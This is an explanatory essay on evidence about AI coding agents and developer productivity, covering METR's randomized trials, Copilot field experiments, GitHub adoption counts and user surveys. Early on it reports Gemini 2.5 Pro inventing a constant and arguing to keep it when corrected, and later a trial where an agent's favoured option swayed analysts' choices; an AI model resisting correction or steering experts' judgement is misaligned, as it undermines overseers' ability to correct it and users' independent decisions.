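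Denicola's observations of the agent are more informative. When it wrote tests for jsdom, it didn't follow conventions that were visible in dozens of neighbouring files, duplicated names and added needless comments. Denicola would refine the instructions until the agent produced three or four good tests in a row, but then it would go wrong again. It was also surprisingly bad at turning the official specifications for web browsers into code. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept adding a constant that the specification doesn't contain, because older parts of the standard had constants like it, and it produced arguments for keeping the constant when corrected.

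Denicola still found repetitive work more enjoyable with AI. Getting the agent to do everything with as little help as possible became a kind of game, which was more fun than writing dozens of similar tests by hand, though probably not faster. On the tasks without AI, Denicola simply wrote code in a program Denicola knew well. This may partly explain why the developers misjudged the effect of AI, since time feels different when watching and correcting an agent than when typing the same code for the tenth time.

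### Where the time went

To see how the developers spent their time, METR had people label 128 of the screen recordings, 143 hours in all, in steps of about ten seconds. After discarding recordings with problems, Becker and colleagues compared 74 of them. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

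Developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and about 4% waiting. Together, that is about 15 minutes of a task that takes 119 minutes with AI. These shares may differ for longer tasks, because METR labelled the shorter recordings first. According to Newman, many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from this comparison.

The recordings, together with surveys, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks, allowed Becker and colleagues to examine 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence against six:

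- The developers did use AI when they could. They left it out in only 16.4% of the recorded AI-allowed tasks.
- They rarely cheated. Labellers found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings.
- Switching to an unfamiliar editor wasn't the cause, since developers who used similar editors under both conditions took 24% longer with AI.
- Unfinished tasks didn't distort the comparison. Developers who finished everything they had committed to took 21% longer.
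- Measuring time by the length of the recordings instead of by the developers' own reports hardly changed the result, and neither did other statistical models.
- The models weren't outdated at the time.

Five explanations for the slowdown remained. One is over-optimism, which helps explain how AI could slow down developers who were free to stop using it. They had no reason to stop if they thought it was saving them time.

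Another is that the developers already knew their projects well. They lost more time on the kinds of tasks they had often done before and on tasks they could do from memory. One said the agent could never do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. The same developers often found AI helpful when the work was unfamiliar. One who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone commits code) thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

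The AI was also unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. By the earlier formula, r < ph, a suggestion with a 44% chance of being good saves time only if checking it takes less than 44% of the time needed to write the code by hand. That is harder to achieve for people who know a program well, because they write code for it quickly. Three quarters of these developers also read every line that the AI wrote, which takes time.

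The remaining two explanations are the size of the projects and the unwritten knowledge they require. Developers reported that the AI, like a new contributor, made strange changes in other parts of the code or edited the wrong place. One explained that a line had to stay because of an odd case involving old data that the model could not have known about. These explanations are plausible, but they rest mainly on interviews and on comparisons with earlier experiments that used smaller programs. Becker and colleagues call their whole analysis of causes speculative because the trial was too small for firm answers about subgroups.

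That leaves ten explanations that they could neither support nor rule out. One that deserves more attention than it usually gets is that some of the 19% slowdown may reflect how people behave in a study of AI. METR had told developers to use AI only as much as they found productive, but Newman reports that those who did 176 of the 246 tasks described themselves as "experimenting with AI" or "using as much AI as possible". The developers who did the other 70 said that they had used it as normal. They lost less time than the others, but didn't save any.

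### Sixteen developers and an interval close to zero

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects to the trial's statistics. Each developer did all the tasks on a list, in any order, so one task could affect the next, whereas in a drug trial one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient. A developer might learn to use Cursor over several tasks, get tired, or save the AI-allowed tasks for the evening. METR's equation treats such effects as random noise unrelated to whether AI was allowed. It also assumes that AI multiplies everyone's time by the same factor. Recht calls the error bars "made up" and concludes that the design can't support a precise estimate of the speedup.

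Becker and colleagues can answer part of this. The slowdown stayed about the same when they left out up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed tasks, which suggests that learning didn't matter much. No developer reported saving one kind of task for a particular time of day, although the researchers concede that they can't rule it out. The effect did differ between people, as about three quarters of the developers took longer with AI and the rest didn't. The 19% is therefore an average over this particular group, but it is still meaningful. The equation isn't responsible for the slowdown either, because the average times under each condition, which are all Recht would prefer to report, differ by 34%.

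However, Recht is right about the precision. The interval from 2% to 39% mainly reflects how much the result could have varied with different tasks and random assignments. METR didn't choose its developers at random, so the interval can't show what would have happened with 16 others. When Becker and colleagues allowed for variation between developers by resampling both people and tasks, the interval, whose lower end was already only 2%, became somewhat wider. Recht also asked METR to release the data so that others could check the results. The data are now public, and Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, offers them to statistics students as an exercise.

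A 2026 reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, examines what the trial implies about AI assistance in general. Trials of the same treatment usually have results that differ by more than chance would explain, because they involve different people and conditions. A single trial can't show how large those differences are, so the reanalysis uses typical values from collections of medical and economic trials. It estimates a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed developers down on average, depending on the assumptions. With one set of values from economics, the average effect could range from 55% less time to 193% more. These ranges depend heavily on the values taken from other trials, and AI assistance may not vary as medical treatments do. Even without the calculation, the trial is fairly good evidence of a slowdown among these 16 people but very weak evidence about developers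 elsewhere.

### Would more practice have helped?

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial. Willison (2025) suggested that AI tools take much longer to learn than people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers who were just starting to learn them. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI, which seemed to support this.

Nate Rush, one of the two lead researchers, replied to Willison that inexperience doesn't explain why this trial came out differently, because earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience of their tools. Nearly all the developers in this trial had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most reviewers had expected prompting to be the skill that mattered. Rush also pointed out that long practice with AI could make developers worse at working without it, which would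 increase the measured speedup even if their work with AI hadn't improved. He accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire, and that the trial provided no evidence about those.

In the trial, results didn't improve noticeably over the first 50 hours of using Cursor, which is evidence against the idea that brief training would help. Only that one developer was thought to have more than 50 hours of experience with it. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had made a mistake on the survey and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. That developer had taken longer with AI. Including both developers changes the estimate for experienced users from a speedup of about 25% to no effect. Willison's theory remains possible for expert users, since two people are too few to rule it out, but the trial no longer offers much support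 for it.

### Time, effort and value

METR measured how long developers spent on a task, which is only one of the things they care about. Newman suggests that some of the extra time may have been easier, since correcting code can be less tiring than writing it. One developer said that work with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that a mistaken belief about speed fully explains this, and think the developers were getting something of value from Cursor.

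The developers may also have taken longer with AI because they did more work on those tasks, but the evidence for this is weak. They added 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, and extra features or better tests in those lines might have been worth the time. However, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16), and more lines can just mean wordier code. The researchers told Newman that when they read the code, they saw at most a slight tendency towards more tests and comments. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks also had a smaller slowdown than the others, whereas this explanation predicts a larger one.

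As far as METR could tell, the quality of the work was similar whether or not AI was allowed. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on further changes to AI-allowed tasks and 9 minutes on the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody measured how much the finished work was worth to the projects or their users. Time per task is a poor guide to value if AI leads people to take on different work, as METR (2026) reports it did for some developers in its follow-up experiment.

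### Where and when the result applied

Many critics objected that METR had picked a setting in which AI was likely to do badly. Becker and colleagues largely agree. They caution that their developers and projects don't represent most software work, and that the results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also say the trial is no evidence against better ways of using the same models, or against a speedup from future models in the same setting. METR still expected people to overgeneralise, and thought many would see only the main chart, so it added details about the developers and their projects to the chart's title and subtitle.

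In that setting, the result was informative because the same models did well on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that, on several of the trial's projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution without help, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A maintainer has to finish such a patch and may find it quicker to write it all from scratch.

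The trial found that AI tools from early 2025 probably slowed down a group of very experienced developers on short tasks in large projects they knew well, and that the developers didn't notice. "AI slows developers down" leaves out those conditions, most of which no longer describe how people use AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour on METR's scale, compared with about a work week for GPT-6 Astra. Denicola, looking back in mid-2025, already thought it would be better to write detailed instructions for all nine AI-allowed tasks, run an agent on each at the same time, and review one agent's code while the others worked. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, although its follow-up experiment couldn't reliably measure by how much.

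## What do later and larger trials show?

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and more developers. As before, developers listed real tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some smaller and younger than those in the first trial.

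Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, estimated that AI reduced the returning developers' time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time.

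Some people nevertheless shared the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) corrects this reading in *METR’s developer productivity research*. The 18% is an estimate for ten people. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) analysed all the published data together and got a saving of about 6%.

There is better evidence that something changed between the two trials. If the two estimates were independent, the difference between 19% more time in the first and 18% less in the second would be about 2.3 standard errors, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But only ten of the original 16 developers are in the second estimate, and those who came back may have differed from those who didn't.

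### Tasks that never entered the trial

METR considers its new data an unreliable signal, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI. One of the original participants was "torn" about returning because they liked using AI. Among the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours.

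Random assignment can't correct for this, because it only balances the tasks that enter the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take 9.5 hours and the other two take 1 hour. All ten take 100 hours by hand and 78 hours with AI, so AI saves 22%. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial compares 80 hours with 76 and finds a saving of 5%. That is the correct answer for the eight tasks and a poor guide to the developer's work. (METR's equation averages proportional changes instead of adding up hours. On all ten tasks it would give a saving of 39%, so withholding the two would matter even more.)

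METR notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. But in the example, withholding a fifth of the tasks hides more than three quarters of the saving. The size of the bias also depends on how unusual the missing tasks are, and the trial has no data on them.

TFD tried to estimate it anyway. AI saved about 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data and resembled the most favourable cases in it, which gave an overall saving of 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large saving and doesn't present 20% as a best guess, but the true figure could still be higher. If developers withhold the jobs that AI cuts from 20 hours to two, for example, the submitted tasks contain nothing similar from which to extrapolate.

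METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse because developers who liked using AI got less compensation for working without it. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the tasks that turn out to be slow without AI, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

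Agents also made it harder to record how long tasks took. A developer might write instructions for ten minutes, work on something else for an hour while the agent runs, and then review its code for ten minutes. That task takes 20 minutes of attention but 80 minutes from start to finish. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also told METR that they wrote more tests and documentation when they could use AI, which a comparison of task times doesn't measure.

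METR thinks AI probably saved these developers more time than its estimates show, because most of these problems lower the estimates. It listed six ways to continue, each of which gives up something the original design had. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, observe developers' ordinary work, or improve its questionnaires. It could also give everyone the same task, assign AI use by developer instead of by task, or keep testing what agents can do alone.

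### Assigning people instead of tasks

When a trial randomizes AI access by developer rather than by individual task, each developer does all their work in one condition and has no reason to hold back particular tasks. Researchers can count what each developer finishes over several months, so it doesn't matter if someone runs several agents at once. But developers who dislike doing half their work without AI will be even less willing to do all of it that way. The trial also needs many more developers, because they no longer serve as their own comparison.

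*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines data from trials of GitHub Copilot that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran between 2022 and 2023. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

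That is a wide range for a trial 300 times the size of METR's first one. One reason is that the researchers counted pull requests, and developers at Microsoft completed less than one a week on average. A developer there completed none in almost two thirds of weeks. Another reason is that many people who got access to Copilot didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders about five months later raised this to 42.5%, but soon afterwards the control group began asking for Copilot, and the company ended the experiment.

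To estimate the effect on people who use the tool, Cui and colleagues essentially divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in use. If 40% of one group use Copilot, nobody in the other group does, and the first group completes 10% more tasks, the gain per user is 10% / 0.4 = 25%. This assumes that the offer of Copilot doesn't affect the output of people who don't use it. The division also magnifies the uncertainty, so a margin of error of 8 points becomes 20. A trial with 40% take-up needs about six times as many people as one with full take-up to measure the gain per user with the same precision.

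Microsoft assigned some developers individually and others by team. Team assignment is useful because a developer without Copilot may have to review the extra code of a colleague who has it, or may learn a trick from that colleague, and either would distort a comparison between the two. But people on the same team tend to have similar output, so each additional teammate adds less information. The 1,130 developers assigned by team were in groups of 6.2 on average. If the output of teammates had a correlation of 0.2, for example, they would provide only as much information as about 550 developers assigned individually.

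The Copilot of 2022 and 2023 was an autocomplete tool, not an agent, so the 26% figure doesn't estimate how agents affect productivity. It also doesn't contradict METR's first trial, because in the Microsoft data recent hires and junior staff gained clearly, while long-serving and senior developers, who are more like METR's participants, did not.

The best agent trial with this design studied research rather than software products. Starting in March 2026, researchers gave two months of free Claude Code access to 400 randomly chosen quantitative social scientists who did not yet use coding agents regularly. Another 560 were in the control group, and about four in five people in each group answered the last survey, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months, those given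 access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Because Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study, the lack of a gain in papers is more credible than a large gain would have been.

The trial estimated that people offered the agent produced 3.5% more papers, with an interval from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more, so it didn't rule out an effect. Six months is also short in a field where a paper often takes years, and some of the additional projects may still become papers. The two groups also didn't differ much in how they worked. For data analysis, 42% of those given access used AI, compared with 35% of the control group, who were free to get it elsewhere. Using an agent could therefore have a larger effect than being offered one for free.

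The researchers also followed 248 social scientists who had adopted coding agents before the trial. They posted 27% more papers than the others, far above 14.5%, the upper end of the trial's interval. Much of the difference probably reflects the kind of person who adopts new tools early, so simply comparing users with non-users could overstate the agent's effect. Experienced users may also get more out of an agent than people who have just received one. The trial couldn't test that, because researchers can't randomly assign an agent to people who already rely on one. METR had lost its keenest users for a similar reason.

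The results of these trials can't be put on one scale because METR measured hours per task, the companies counted pull requests, and the social scientists reported projects and papers. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants, with a single study typically using five. They also found that favourable results were more common where studies recorded impressions than where they used objective measures or statistical tests.

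### Giving everyone the same task

Researchers can avoid the problem of withheld tasks by assigning the tasks themselves, as in the 2023 Copilot experiment, where everyone wrote the same simple web server. Because everyone does the same work, researchers can compare quality as well as speed, and use tests that participants never see. But the result depends on whether the tasks resemble real work. Participants also usually don't know the code, so such a trial can't show how an agent affects a maintainer with five years' experience of a project.

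The largest trial of this kind took place at an Indian IT services firm in August 2026. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees to three groups and expected about 5,000 of them to turn up. One group worked without AI, another had GitHub Copilot with Claude Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's models in the trial, and the third could also use the larger Sonnet and Opus models. Everyone got the same 14 programming tasks, in two blocks of three and a half hours. The tasks were to add features to an internal program whose code had never been online, so no model could have memorised it. The trial's entry in a public registry contains no results.

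Its design solves several problems that METR had. The firm switched off its employees' usual AI tools, and people learned which group they were in only when they logged in, so nobody could stay away because they had been denied AI. The researchers also had the models attempt every task alone, so they can compare a person using AI with the same AI working without the person. This comparison bears on whether agents could replace some of these workers as well as whether agents help them.

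In one block, participants get each task as a precise specification. In the other, they read the transcript of an interview in which someone without technical training explains what they need. Both formats contain all the necessary information, but participants have to extract it from the transcript. Bennett and colleagues expect AI to help less with the interview tasks. If they are right, trials that use only precise specifications overstate how much AI helps with work that begins with a conversation.

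The researchers removed every task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given only the specification. That makes sense for a study of what people contribute, but it leaves out tasks on which AI would save the most time, much as METR's developers did. The trial also includes employees from sales and similar departments who don't normally write code. The researchers thought it unfair to make them program without AI, so they assigned all of them to the AI groups. The estimated benefit for these employees will depend partly on the assumption that they would have scored zero without AI.

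METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot with a fixed task in which nobody had to give up AI. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

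Few developers would refuse to take part in a trial that gives everyone a capable agent, but such a trial measures only the gain from one model to the next. Without knowing how much Opus 4.6 helped, nobody can work out from the 1.8 how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI. The task also suits agents unusually well, because an agent can run the script and see at once whether a change made it faster. A single task can't represent research in general, but this one suggests that results from early 2026 may already understate how much the newest models help with some work.

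The tools and the setting can matter as much as the date. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, studied four engineers at a German-speaking firm that programs industrial robots. On each of two days, every engineer worked half the day with an agent and half without it, reversing the order on the second day (a crossover design). Each engineer served as their own comparison, as in METR's trials, but everyone did the same kinds of tasks, which their team leader had taken from real projects.

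The agent didn't make the engineers more productive, except when they had to write many nearly identical movement routines. The engineers normally check movements by eye, but the agent worked through text and couldn't see the simulated robot. The firm also couldn't use a commercial model over the internet because its customers' code is confidential, so it ran the agent on its own server with GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available model. Four people are far too few for a general conclusion, and the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

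Work with the agent went better on the second day, eight weeks later, and the code in particular followed the firm's standards more closely. Fares and Herbold take this as evidence of a learning curve and argue that one-day trials miss how people get used to agents. But they had reconfigured the agent between the two days, so that it read the programming manual automatically instead of waiting for the engineers to call up prepared instructions. The improvement may have come from the engineers getting used to the agent, the new configuration or both.

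### Finishing a task without understanding it

Most of these trials end when the participant hands in the work, but programs need changes for years afterwards, and whoever makes them has to understand the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested both productivity and understanding in an experiment with 54 computer science students from two US universities.

The students had 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Each student was randomly assigned either an agent that edited the files directly or a chatbot that couldn't see the code and offered at most five lines of generic example code. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own program while seeing only short extracts of it. They then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, and everyone had to use the chatbot for this.

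Students with the agent finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, which is a large difference for an experiment of this kind. They did only slightly better at adding features, even though most started from a better program. Students who pasted the assignment into the agent or accepted its edits automatically tended to understand less. The students chose these habits themselves, so the experiment doesn't prove that the habits caused the lower scores.

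Balepur and colleagues also report that agent users did worse at adding features than chatbot users whose first programs were equally good. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of the full groups. Nearly everyone with the agent got a good program, but getting one from the limited chatbot took skill, so the chatbot users who managed it may have been better programmers to begin with. The researchers adjusted for scores on a 12-question quiz, which can't fully measure a student's ability.

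The agent used GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026, and a newer one would probably write better programs. It might not improve students' understanding, though, since it would leave them with even less to do. An experiment with 52 developers, reported in Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), is consistent with this. Developers with AI assistance scored lower on a comprehension test, except when they used it to get explanations instead of handing over the work.

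Code written with AI may still be no harder for other developers to work on. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a two-stage experiment with 151 professional developers. AI assistance reduced the median time for the first stage by 30.7%. In the second stage, other developers extended the code without AI. Neither their speed nor the quality of their work differed clearly from that of developers who extended code written by hand. This is compatible with the students' results, because the second-stage developers had to learn unfamiliar code in either case. The experiment therefore couldn't detect whether the original developers understood their code less well after using AI, which matters most when the same people maintain a project for years.

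People who review an agent's work may also have less influence on it than they think. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. At points that called for judgement, the agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If each decision had two options, they would have matched the agent about half the time without its influence. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the trial doesn't show how often the analysts would have accepted a wrong answer.

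## What do usage figures and users' own estimates show?

The largest trials of AI tools involved a few thousand people, while OpenAI reported more than 5 million weekly users of Codex in June 2026 (cited in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, 2026). It seems unlikely that so many people would keep using agents that didn't work. How much this proves depends on who uses the agents, what they use them for, and whether they have a choice.

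### Counting agents on GitHub

Outsiders can't check a vendor's user numbers, but they can look for the traces that agents leave in public code. These include instruction files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, commits that list an agent as author or co-author, and pull requests from branches with names that identify the agent. For *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched for such traces in 128,018 active GitHub projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. On 21 February 2026, 22.2% of the projects had at least one.

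They also estimated how many projects they had missed. Only 61% of the projects with instruction files also had commits that could be linked to an agent. If agent commits are equally hard to detect in projects without instruction files, the share of those projects using agents rises from 11.5% to 18.9%, which brings the total for all projects to 28.7%. This correction is too large if many projects added an instruction file and then stopped using agents, and too small if developers who hide one kind of trace usually hide the other.

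Coding agents are far more common in new GitHub projects than in older ones. In April 2026, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues found traces of them in at least 71.8% of projects created since the end of August 2025 (*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, 2026).

One file or one commit is enough for a project to count as a user, so the share of commits is much lower than the share of projects. For *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, Nesbitt (2026) scanned the repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. For *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) counted signed commits in 1,226 established repositories. Amplifying (2026), a company that tracks coding agents, sampled 1,990 of the most recent public pull requests.

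| What they counted | When | Share with agent traces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that existed by August 2025 | February 2026 | 22% to 29% | Robbes and colleagues |
| Projects created since then | April 2026 | 72% to 76% | Robbes and colleagues |
| Commits to widely used packages | August 2025 | 0.5% | Nesbitt |
| Commits to widely used packages | July 2026 | 5.3% | Nesbitt |
| Commits to established repositories | June 2025 to August 2026 | 5.9% | Horikawa and colleagues |
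| Recent public pull requests | 1 December 2026 | 17.8% | Amplifying |

Counts of agent use depend heavily on where researchers look. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but a search for the agent's own account name would have found only 3.3% of them. The paper found traces of Codex in just 843 commits, although another data set contains 814,522 of its pull requests. Codex works mainly through pull requests, and when a maintainer squashes one into a single commit, the agent's name often disappears. Codex would therefore seem almost unused in a study of commits, as would Claude Code in a study of pull requests.

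Developers can also turn signatures off, and some have reason to. Horikawa and colleagues describe a media player project whose maintainer closed a pull request adding 8,770 lines because it was probably AI-generated, although the contributor claimed to have used AI only for autocompletion. Software can't reliably settle such disputes. When Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures and trained programs to recognise agents' commits, only a third of the commits that the best program flagged were known to be by agents. The researchers had to treat every unsigned commit as human, so some of the rest may also have been agents' work.

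For these reasons the counts are more likely too low than too high. But a signature doesn't show how much of the work the agent did, because the developer may have rewritten most of the agent's code before committing it or committed it without reading it.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau runs the soundest survey of AI use by firms, covering 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a rotating sample of 1.2 million. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the results, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on the same survey, found that the 18% of businesses that used AI at the time employed 32% of workers, and that 57% of those businesses used it in three or fewer business functions.

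Other sources give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. This figure appears to come from an index published by Ramp, a payments company, which stood at 55.9% that month. The index covers businesses in Ramp's transaction data, and it counts a business as paying for AI if it makes one payment in a month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Ramp's customers may well be quicker to buy software than the average restaurant or building firm.

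Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

All these surveys also count chatbots and other kinds of AI, so they can't show how many firms use agents. They count a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one where agents write most of the code.

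### What continued use can prove

Usage is strongest as evidence when people pay for an agent themselves, have used it for months and could stop at any time. They try it on their own work, including the parts that no benchmark covers. They learn how long its patches take to check and whether a fix still works a month later. A decision to renew the subscription therefore draws on a good deal of information that a test score leaves out.

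Developers also compare agents and abandon some of them. About a third of the projects Robbes and colleagues found using agents had traces of more than one. Khosravani and Mockus counted 3,543 commits by the OpenHands agent in January 2025 and 607 that October. In the repositories Nesbitt scanned, commits co-authored by Claude Code rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026, after Anthropic released two new models in February. Over the same months, Cursor's rose from 1 to 48 and Copilot's from 1 to 2. General enthusiasm for AI would probably have spread the increase more evenly. The timing suggests developers respond to how well a model works, although publicity around a release could have a similar effect.

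A freely chosen subscription shows only that the buyer expects it to be worth more than it costs. Suppose a developer's time is worth $100 an hour and an agent costs $200 a month. The agent pays for itself if it saves two of the 160 hours in a working month, or 1.25%. So a sale is good evidence that the agent is useful for something, but not of how useful it is, because the developer would have reason to buy it whether it saved 2% of their time or 50%.

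Users can also be wrong about how much time an agent saves them, as METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers found. Their accounts are better evidence than a benchmark of where an agent fits into their work, but users can't observe how the same month would have gone without it.

### Mandates, low prices and fashion

Some people use AI because their employer requires it. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, published a memo telling staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and would be part of performance reviews. That August, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast that he had fired engineers who had no good excuse for missing a deadline to try the company's AI tools. Use under such rules is evidence of what managers believe about AI. If a review also rewards the amount of use, employees can raise theirs by giving an agent work that nobody needs.

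A single company's decision can also dominate a public count. In Nesbitt's data, NuGet, the package collection for Microsoft's .NET platform, had the highest share of agent-marked commits among the large collections, at 6.84%. But 2,716 of those commits, or 95.6%, came from repositories that belong to Microsoft and its divisions, and autonomous agents made nearly all of them. Without those repositories, the share falls to 0.88%. Microsoft sells a coding agent, GitHub Copilot, so it has a commercial reason to be seen using one. Its engineers may still find the agent useful, but the company's commits shouldn't be counted as thousands of independent judgements.

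Prices have often been too low to show what heavy use is worth. In July 2025 Anthropic said that one customer on a $200-a-month plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model usage, and it announced weekly limits. The customer clearly thought the work was worth $200, but might not have been willing to pay the full cost. Many employees pay nothing because their employer covers the bill. Robbes and colleagues expect heavier use in industry than in open source partly for this reason.

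Some use also looks like experimentation. The Python tool isort received 49 commits from Copilot's agent in March 2026 and none in the next four months. Of the 353 package repositories with instruction files for agents, 125 had no marked commits all year. Among new projects, Robbes and colleagues found that the topics with the most agent use were overwhelmingly about AI, especially agents. The 72% figure for new projects therefore partly reflects people using agents to build more agents, and is not a good guide to the rate in other areas, such as payroll software.

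### Why low use proves little

Use can also be low for reasons unrelated to what agents can do. Among large organisations, Robbes and colleagues found references to agents in the files of 25.8% of Microsoft's repositories but only 2.3% of repositories at HashiCorp, which makes tools for running cloud services. Both companies could use the same agents. ioBroker, a home-automation project, adopted agents in all 48 of its repositories almost overnight because someone decided to use them, not because the agents had suddenly become able to do the project's work.

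Some obstacles to using agents would remain even if agents never made mistakes. Security rules can prevent use altogether, as they did at the robotics firm that couldn't send its customers' code to a commercial model. Firms that are liable for errors may need a named person to check every change, which removes much of the saving. An old system may run on equipment that an agent can't reach, and some people prefer to keep working as they always have.

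Older projects use agents less. In the February data, 26% of the youngest tenth of projects had traces of agent use in their files, compared with 8% of the oldest tenth. This could mean that agents struggle with old code, or that long-standing maintainers have settled habits. The largest projects were more than twice as likely as the smallest to have such traces. This is only weak evidence against the idea that agents are useless on big programs, because a project with more contributors is more likely to include at least one who uses an agent. Agents also wrote a smaller share of the commits in the largest of these projects.

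A temporary dip in use is even weaker evidence. In September 2025 a chart by the investment firm Apollo Global Management seemed to show AI use slowing at large US companies. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated it with another year of Census data. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, and the share had risen steadily since February. The new figures aren't directly comparable with the original chart's because in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Joining the two series would produce a jump that came partly from the new wording.

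### What technical workers estimate

Usage counts don't measure how much an agent helps, so researchers also ask users. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent estimated that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median estimate was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

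The speed and value estimates differ because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might spend an hour using an agent to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken two days by hand. That is much faster, but if the dashboard is only slightly useful, the researcher's work has become only slightly more valuable. METR asked how valuable respondents, their teams or their managers would find the work because that is closer to what an employer wants to know, but value is harder to judge than speed. Two of METR's three value questions should have given roughly equivalent answers, but they didn't.

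Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's trial found that AI slowed participants down in early 2025, but it involved different people and measured time rather than value.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know how badly people estimate such effects, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They may have been more realistic or overcorrected.

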